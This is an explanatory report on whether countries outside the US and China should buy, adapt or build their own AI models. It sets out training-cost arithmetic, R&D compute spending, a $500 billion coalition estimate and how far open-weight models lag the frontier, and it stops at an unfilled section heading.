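# Should countries outside the United States and China fund their own AI models, alone or together?

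## Buying, adapting or building: the choice governments face

Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and most other governments depend on them. These are foundation models, large models that a developer trains once, at high cost, and then adapts to many uses, from drafting letters to writing software. A frontier model is one at or near the best capability available at a given time. Germany, Japan and Canada have substantial economies but no frontier developer of their own, and writers on the subject call such countries middle powers. Their governments must decide whether to buy models from foreign suppliers, adapt ones that anyone can download, or spend public money on building their own.

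The World Economic Forum, in *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), counted more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy, but only a handful had funded national computing to support it. Singapore has funded the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, Switzerland has Apertus, and the United Arab Emirates has backed Falcon. Lu, Xu and colleagues, some of whom have first-hand knowledge of SEA-LION and Apertus, list these projects in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). They add that governments disclose purchases less often because the contracts are confidential. The public record therefore probably makes building look more common than it is.

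### How a foundation model is made

A foundation model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers make a model by finding good values for these weights, also called parameters. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

Most language models begin with pre-training, in which the developer trains a network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The weights start at random, so the first predictions are worthless. After each batch of text, an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months, and the network gradually learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

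The resulting model can continue a text fluently but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer trains it further on smaller sets of worked examples and rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, attributes a growing part of recent progress to this stage and to extra computing when models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from making models bigger. The last stage is inference, which means running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. The weights normally stay fixed, but every answer takes computing.

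A developer has to pay for pre-training and post-training before it has any users. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only part of the computing. R&D compute covers all computing used to develop models, including experiments and synthetic data (training material that other models generate) as well as final training runs.

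Developing a model costs the same however many people later use it, while inference costs grow with the number of users in each country. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for joint projects on this difference. If a model costs $500 million to develop, that comes to $100 per user for a country with five million users and $1 per user for a company with 500 million, before the cost of serving them.

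Nearly all the cost of making a model comes before the first user, but inference for a popular model can cost more than F, especially if the model reasons at length before it answers. F also recurs, because competing models improve and a government that wants to keep pace has to pay for a successor.

### Four options on one scale

The options differ in how much of this work a government takes on.

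| Option | Weights | Computing | Data | Updates | Still imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to a foreign model | Supplier keeps them | Usually the supplier's or a cloud company's | Requests go to the supplier, unless the government pays for a private copy | Supplier decides | The model, most of the computing, chips |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Government holds a copy | Government's own, or rented | Government chooses what it adds; the original data are largely unknown | Government controls its own changes, but not the next base model | The base model, chips |
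| Train a national model below the frontier | Government or its partner holds them | Own or rented | Developer chooses all of it | Developer decides and pays | Chips, often cloud services, many methods |
| Train a frontier model | As above | Own or rented, on a far larger scale | As above | As above, with no leader to copy | Chips |

The cheapest way to buy access to a model is through an API, which lets government software send requests to the supplier's machines. The government pays by the amount of text processed, needs almost no hardware and can start immediately. But data leave its networks, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. Some vendors also sell a dedicated copy that runs inside a cloud the government has approved. Lu and colleagues note that this keeps the version stable and sensitive data inside that cloud, but saves money only at high volumes of use. Other agencies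 keep their files in their own database and let a purchased model search it. SkillsFuture Singapore, a training agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. This gives an agency more control over its data but doesn't change who holds the model's weights.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters others can download, run and modify. Most models called "open source" are open-weight models, since the developer publishes the parameters but not every detail of the training data and process. A government can continue the training on its own laws, archives and languages, and keep the result. The original developer can't take back downloaded copies, although a licence may limit their use. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military applications. Running a model also costs money, even if the download is free. Kimi K3, which the Chinese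 company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about 35 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type of AI processor.

*Thomson* (2026), a technical report that recommends continued training of open-weight models as a route to sovereignty, argues that after a few rounds of training, reliance on somebody else's starting model hardly matters. It concedes that the architecture, the basic layout of the network, is hard to change late in training. The argument works best for a government that keeps building on the same base. A government that switches to a better foreign base every year still needs foreign developers to keep publishing their models. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, similarly worry that updates and links to outside services can gradually bring back foreign dependence for any model a country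 runs itself.

Training a national model gives control over the data, languages and design from the beginning. Lu and colleagues count a model as national even when the developer is a research institute, a state-owned company or a private firm over which the government has enough influence. In practice the developer is likely to be a fast follower, staying some months behind the frontier by learning from the leaders. One way to learn is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but relying on it requires continued access to the stronger model. Even a mediocre national or adapted model may be worth having as a fallback model, which a government keeps available in case it loses access to better foreign models.

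Only the frontier option could produce a model as capable as the best. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think that only a handful of states can train models at the leaders' pace, but that control over inference, deployment, data and governance is within reach. Abecassis and colleagues agree that no middle power can sustain a frontier programme alone, but think a group could. They list multinational partnership as a separate strategy, alongside importing, adopting open models and backing a national company. It seems clearer to treat partnership as a way of paying for a model, since governments could share the cost of a modest model as easily as the cost of a frontier one.

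All four options depend on imported chips, and training a frontier model in Paris or Tokyo would not change that. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the American company Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. But a chip embargo would do harm more slowly than a supplier closing its API, which stops the service the same day. Installed chips would keep running, and the embargo would hurt mainly when a country needed to expand or replace them.

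### Who supplies the models

The American leaders at the end of 2026 are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok and now part of SpaceX, also train models on a very large scale. These companies mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies these five as probably the developers with the most computing power, though they are not necessarily the five best.

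China's best-known developers, by contrast, publish the weights of many of their models. Governments elsewhere are most likely to encounter models from Moonshot AI, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. A country that plans to adapt Chinese models therefore depends on companies with modest AI revenue to keep publishing them, and on the Chinese government to keep allowing it.

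Middle-sized providers are companies outside the US and China, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, that train their own models on budgets far below the leaders'. The *International AI Safety Report* gives twelve examples of language models from late 2025. Three have American makers, five have Chinese makers and four come from elsewhere: Mistral's, Cohere's, the South Korean EXAONE and the Swiss Apertus. The list isn't a ranking, but it does show that competent models are being built in more countries than frontier models are.

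### Where the computing is

Computing power has spread much less. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, largely from customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together received the remaining 18%, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), which reports the same estimates and gives the period as 2022 to June 2026. The gap is still widening. The American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

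Another often-cited split, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, comes from a count of large chip clusters that Epoch AI made in May 2025. The two sets of figures use different methods, so they are not evidence that China's share fell from 15% to 10%.

Both describe where the chips are, but American companies own a larger share than those locations suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Some of the 18% located outside the United States and China must therefore belong to American firms. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor a site on national territory is enough to establish government control. A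 foreign-owned data centre brings the host country jobs and perhaps some legal authority over the site, but not necessarily the right to decide what runs there.

Germany's public supercomputer Jupiter has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI work. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a similar class of chip, or roughly seventy times as many.

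### Keeping access and making rules stick

Two motives run through the debate, and people who share one do not always share the other.

Sovereign AI here means a state's ability to keep running the AI it needs without the consent of another state or a foreign company. States that rely on foreign models can lose access to them, as happened in June 2026, when a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models temporarily for customers everywhere. Sovereignty also comes in degrees. Singh and Sengupta score it as a weighted sum of control over data, computing, models and norms (by which they mean local languages, values and priorities). The weights are policy choices, so two governments with identical facilities could reasonably disagree about how sovereign they are.

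The EU is the main example of a regulated AI economy, a jurisdiction whose law binds the companies that supply AI models to it. Such a jurisdiction may want its own models so that it can enforce its law without fearing that foreign suppliers will leave. A government can have legal power over suppliers without secure access to models, or the reverse. The EU can fine an American company, but it could still lose that company's service soon afterwards. A country that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it for years, yet have no say over how Moonshot or Alibaba trains the next one. Singh and Sengupta make part of this point when they observe that rules on where data must be stored may give a government oversight but do not remove its dependence on foreign clouds and pre-trained models.

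What a government should buy depends partly on its motive. A state that fears being cut off by foreign suppliers might need only a tested fallback model and the chips to run it. One that wants bargaining power over those suppliers needs a substitute good enough that its citizens and companies would switch to it.

Public money for a national model is wasted if buying access or adapting an open-weight model would have met the same need for less. Whether it would have depends on prices, the length of the lag behind the frontier and the likelihood of losing access. Sharing the cost might change the answer. Middle-sized providers could pool their development work, or governments could pay for it together, and either would divide the development cost F among more users. But a partner may be tempted to free-ride, benefiting from a shared project without paying towards it. Governments often guard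 against unequal bargains with a rule of fair return, which gives each member contracts in proportion to what it pays, but this rule can send the work to places that are not the best at doing it.

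## What it costs to build a frontier model and keep it current

Estimates of the cost of a frontier model range from a few hundred million dollars to $500 billion. The low figures usually cover one training run or one model, while the high ones cover years of research, data centres and staff. A government that needs a research programme but budgets only for a training run will run out of money long before it reaches the frontier.

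### The price of a single training run

Training a model takes a vast number of arithmetical operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, turn that number into a price with a short formula:

Cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

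Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could complete in a second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, which is below 1 because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 550 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10^26 operations. Denain and Wu use the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. At 30% utilisation, the chip performs about 1.07×10^18 operations an hour, so training would take about 94 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $187 million.

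To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 43,000 of these chips running continuously. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer would take more than five months, and nobody else could use it during that time.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and price. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% plausible for pre-training, and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run costs between about $120 million and $560 million. A new national team would probably start near the bottom of the utilisation range, because keeping tens of thousands of chips busy takes skill.

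Post-training makes the estimate even less certain. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers that are then rewarded, and generating them uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same computation costs three times as much at 10% utilisation as at 30%.

The formula also assumes that the developer rents its chips. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated training costs for up to 45 frontier models in two ways, using either rental prices or the cost of energy and wear on chips the developer owned. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average. A government with its own data centre could therefore train more cheaply, provided it had other work for the chips after the run.

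### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

A budget of $187 million would be enough only for a developer that already knew exactly what to train. Researchers have to train smaller models and compare them to find out which data and methods work. Some of the models they train are never released.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats researchers and computing as inputs that limit each other, since ideas are of little use until they are tested, and testing them takes computing. Tadepalli takes one formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Doubling the computing for the same staff would then speed up progress by about 37%, while doubling both would double it. The exponents are rough, but if the two inputs do limit each other, a country can't make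 up for a shortage of chips just by hiring good researchers.

Denain and Wu measured how much developers spend on this extra work. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used the R&D compute spending that the companies disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. They applied the cost formula to the models that MiniMax and Z.ai had released, matching each period of spending with releases one quarter later because companies pay for a model some months before releasing it. To allow for uncertainty about utilisation, prices and some operation counts, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges.

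| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

All three companies spent most of their R&D compute money on work other than training the models they released, even though OpenAI's budget was more than twenty times either of the others'.

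MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be below 12.3%, since its figure counts only computing services bought from other companies and leaves out research on its own machines.

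The percentages are also shares of spending, not of computing operations. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, but their ratios are a better guide to a realistic budget than the price of a run. A programme that spent $187 million a year on final runs would need about $1.9 billion of R&D compute at OpenAI's ratio, or about $830 million at MiniMax's. A developer could skip some of the experiments only if it were content to follow the leaders rather than match them.

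Developers also have to pay research staff. Cottier and colleagues broke down the development costs of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67% of the total, staff (including pay in shares) for 29% to 49%, and energy for 2% to 6%. For every dollar spent on hardware and energy, the developers spent about 40 to 95 cents on research staff.

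### What the leading developers spend now

Spending has risen far above OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million spent in 2023. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

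These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are not the price of a model. Epoch AI splits Anthropic's estimated 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The split relies on press reports, and Epoch calls it somewhat speculative. If research took the same share of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, it cost about $6 billion.

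The real figure was probably lower. Anthropic's computing bill rose by 382% in a year while its revenue rose by 1,127%, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so serving customers has probably used a growing share of its chips. But even $5 billion would equal what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in all of 2024.

The price of computing also depends on how far ahead a developer orders it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and blamed it mainly on short-term computing contracts. The company said in its share prospectus that such computing "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). MarketWatch puts the short-term agreements at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's computing bill.

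Anthropic has responded by ordering much further ahead. By the end of September 2026 it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030.

Governments would face the same choice. A ministry that receives its budget one year at a time would have to pay the highest hourly rate for computing. A long contract would lower the rate, but the ministry would still owe the money if the project failed or a new government cancelled it.

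### Why the bill comes back every year

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval: 2.0 to 3.1). They counted a model as frontier if, when it was released, it was among the ten models trained with the most computing power. On this trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The study dates from June 2024, so its growth rate is best treated as a historical estimate.

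Newer figures measure slightly different things. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. That figure covers every buyer and use. The leaders' spending on computing has risen faster, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but it includes inference.

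Together, these series suggest that the research budget needed to stay at the frontier at least doubles each year, and perhaps triples, though none of them measures exactly that.

The growth rate of spending matters more than the starting amount. Suppose a programme spends $1.9 billion on R&D compute in its first year, as in the example above. Over four years, that compute would cost about $8 billion if the annual budget stayed flat, $45 billion if it grew 2.4-fold a year and $78 billion if it tripled each year. If a programme matched a leader's budget in the first year, then kept its own flat while the leader's tripled annually, it would have a ninth of the leader's budget two years later.

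Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, as Epoch AI notes, and investors could put in only so much more. But a slowdown would help a national programme only if it came before the programme ran out of money.

A flat budget might be acceptable if models held their value. A model that sorts tax correspondence well in March will sort it just as well in December, but its commercial value falls when somebody releases a better or cheaper one. Customers who are free to switch will do so, and the supplier has to cut its price to keep the rest. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take for middle powers to build a frontier model, Leicht (2026) judges that even a model that reaches the frontier "helps for about three months".

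The accounts of Anthropic, a company near the top of the market, provide some indirect evidence. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, equal to about 5% of second-quarter revenue. Its quarterly growth also slowed, from about 144% to 47%.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. But Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, so the slowdown doesn't show exactly how quickly a lead loses value. Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half in three months.

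How much depreciation matters depends on what the government wants the model for. A fallback model keeps most of its value as long as it can do the jobs the government intends it for. If the aim is to win customers from OpenAI or Google, the model may be uncompetitive within months unless the developer is already working on its successor. A government with that aim has to commit to an annual budget with no obvious end date.

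### Leicht's estimate of $500 billion

In his essay *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tries to estimate the full cost of such a commitment. He wrote it in June 2026, just after the American export-control order against Anthropic's models. The essay describes a coalition of democracies that sets up its own frontier developer over four years. Leicht doubts that governments will ever do this, partly because the members would have to stay united under American pressure.

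| Item | Cost ($ billion) | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts with their buildings |
| Political compensation | 80 | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and money for people whom the project harms |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies |
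| Company buyouts | 25 | Teams, data and intellectual property from about half of the existing sector |
| Interim computing | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new data centres open |
| Energy | 13 | $10 billion for grids and power stations, $3 billion for running costs |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 | AI systems that write software, for the first 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

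The items do add up to roughly $500 billion, far more than the $45 billion or $78 billion in the example above. The main reason is that Leicht starts from the computing capacity a leading American company has on order today and assumes the coalition buys it outright. He reasons that the project would need less compute for inference than an American company, because it would have few users for most of the four years, but perhaps more for R&D.

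Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that rate, five to six gigawatts would cost $190 billion to $228 billion to build. Leicht's figure for this, his largest item, is about 30% to 45% higher. He deliberately includes a premium because the project would have little experience of building data centres and would be competing for scarce chips. It is hard to tell whether the premium should be that large, but it is not obviously wrong.

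A more serious doubt is whether 3 million chips would still be enough. Leicht sized the project by one American company's build-out schedule as of June. Anthropic's payments due before the end of 2030 now total $447.5 billion, and it can add to them. Those payments also cover inference for a very large business, so the coalition wouldn't need to match them in full. Still, they suggest that $500 billion is the right order of magnitude but an optimistic upper limit.

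Leicht's arithmetic for the $65 billion staff bill is loose. He allows $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff and $10 billion for the shares that recruits forfeit, which adds up to $62.5 billion. He also puts the senior researchers' pay at $5 million to $8 million a year each, which would come to $3 billion to $5 billion over four years, not $10 billion. Correcting both points would lower the staff bill to about $56 billion but barely change the project's total cost. His assumption that 3,000 technical staff would cost an average of $3.3 million each per year matters more. His reason is that the project could not offer valuable shares and would have to pay in cash.

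Leicht's allowance of $25 billion for interim computing looks low. He notes that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster from xAI, so the allowance would cover that cluster for only 20 months. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX, xAI's owner, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. If the coalition's data centres opened late, it would have to rent in that market for longer than planned.

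Leicht writes that he is no expert on chips and data centres and that his numbers there "might be off by a lot", though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. He describes his breakdown of staff costs as speculation. He expects it would take $80 billion in political compensation to keep voters and industries from turning against the project, but he gives no calculation for that figure. Some of the money would go on measures governments were already considering, such as cheaper electricity for industry, so not all of it is an extra cost of AI.

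The estimate also doesn't subtract any money taxpayers could recover. They would own the developer and could sell part of it if it succeeded. But the estimate covers only four years, and Leicht expects governments to keep subsidising the project for the foreseeable future.

Most of the estimated cost comes from competing at the frontier. Chips, interim computing and energy make up about two-thirds of the total, and all three would fall roughly in proportion if a government wanted less computing. Political compensation would fall too, since a project that didn't draw several gigawatts would anger fewer neighbours and affect electricity prices less. A government that funded an existing company could leave out the buyouts.

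Staff costs would fall less evenly. The $10 billion for forfeited shares and the highest salaries would be needed only if the project recruits from the leading American companies, but even a modest model needs a competent team of some minimum size. The $3 billion for coding agents might not shrink much, because a small team has at least as much reason as a large one to use the best tools.

Leicht argues against building a cut-down version. If America withholds its best models, he says, a second-rate substitute won't meet the need, and if America keeps selling them, importing is better value. His argument is about how useful a cheaper model would be, so it doesn't settle whether one could be built for much less than $500 billion.

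Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion to the cost of the full project, according to the written summary of his interview with Reed (2026), recorded on 19 June 2026. That would put the cost near $600 billion by the end of 2026. In the interview, Leicht called his figures "educated guesses". The $100 billion estimate may be too low, because it implies that the cost would rise by about 40% in the first year, while the American companies against which he measured the project have been tripling or quadrupling their spending on computing.

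## What it costs to follow some months behind the frontier

A fast follower can match the leaders' capability within months, using a small fraction of their computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5.8×10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5 and 5×10^26 for Grok 4. At 30% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the three runs would have cost about $11 million, $124 million and $936 million respectively.

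The comparison is rough because Epoch AI labels its computing estimates for the two American models speculative, and each score could be off by several points. The computing figures also leave out research and development beyond the final training run, which is one reason Leicht calls the low training costs often quoted for Chinese models "wildly misleading". But American developers also use this extra computing, so it doesn't explain why GPT-5 took eleven times as much computing to train as Kimi K2.5.

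### Why a follower pays less

Some of the saving comes from methods that other developers have published. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only part of the network. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so training it takes less than a tenth of the computing needed for a network of the same size that uses every parameter. A follower can copy the design without repeating the failed attempts that preceded it.

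Knowing which ideas work saves money even when nobody has published the details. Suppose a leader tries ten ideas at $10 million each and one succeeds. The leader has spent $100 million, while a follower that knows which one worked might reproduce it for $10 million or $20 million. Denain and Wu note that ideas also spread through rumours, that developers can study a rival's model to work out how its makers built it, and that it helps to know something is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. *How far behind are open models?* calculates that DeepSeek's R1 passed the same performance threshold 4.3 months later.

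Distillation is a cheaper way for a follower to get training material than paying experts to write worked examples. The follower sends many problems to a stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each had cost 10 cents, the total would have been $1.3 million, or about 1% of what MiniMax spends on R&D compute in a year.

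A follower that waits also gets more for its money, because newer chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result.

If followers can skip many experiments, they should use a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Even with a similar share, Z.ai could have spent much less than OpenAI on both experiments and final runs.

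### Falling prices help buyers more than followers

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

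The rate of decline depends heavily on the test. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold.

All these figures measure the price of using a model, not of developing one, so a government can't conclude from them that a $1.9 billion research programme would cost $146 million if it waited a year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce both costs. But suppliers also cut prices because rivals appear, and a developer may spend more on training so that a small model can give good answers cheaply.

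Falling prices hurt a follower that hopes to sell its model. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by about 66% a quarter. At that rate, the price would drop by almost 90% before a developer six months behind the leader reached the same level. The cheaper competitor might be the leader itself, since OpenAI makes both o3 and Luna. For this reason, Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than it appears. A government that only uses models benefits from the lower prices whichever company wins.

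### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find the first closed model that reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this using an index of general capability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

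In cybersecurity, the lag seems to be longer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks that a model has to attack without human help. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the networks, about as well as those released just under seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

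Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for the lag behind the frontier is six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leaders had by then reached 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests.

| What was compared | Date of estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
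|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | Average of leading models | 3 months |
| General capability | May 2026 | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| General capability | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General capability | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

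The first two rows are Epoch AI averages. The estimates use different tests, so they don't establish a trend. AISI, which used the same kind of test throughout, found that the cybersecurity gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

A lag measured on one day can also mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release, only because time passed. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias that makes the lag look longer than it is. Benchmarks usually include more closed models, so a closed model is more likely to cross a threshold first by luck.

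The gap varies even within cybersecurity. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%.

Open-weight models may be worse at office work than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including data analysis and short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did fairly well on clearly defined tasks, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

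Mistral is the best-known follower outside the US and China. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Raschka still ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in early December, so Large 4 probably trails a Chinese follower as well as the American leaders. Large 4 is easier to run than Kimi K3, though, because at one byte per parameter its weights would fit on about 13 H100 chips instead of 35.

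### Adapting a model costs far less than training one

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, without training a new base model. According to the company's announcement, "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* notes that GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, with no regional limits. A developer in Canada or Japan could legally have started from the same weights.

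Continuing to train an existing model costs far less than training a new one. The $187 million training run uses 30 trillion tokens. Training the same model on another 300 billion tokens of laws, archives and text in the national language would take 1% as many operations and cost about $1.9 million. Even if experiments and failed attempts multiplied that by ten, the total would be about $19 million, compared with about $1.9 billion of R&D compute for a full programme at OpenAI's ratio. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so an upgrade as ambitious as GLM-5.3 would cost more. Either approach also needs staff, and chips to run the finished model.

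A government would have to repeat much of this work whenever it moved to a better base model. But at $19 million each time, it could do so a hundred times for the cost of one year of the full programme.

Training from scratch therefore makes sense mainly when a government has to know everything that went into the model or can't find a base model it is willing to rely on.

### Will developers keep publishing their weights?

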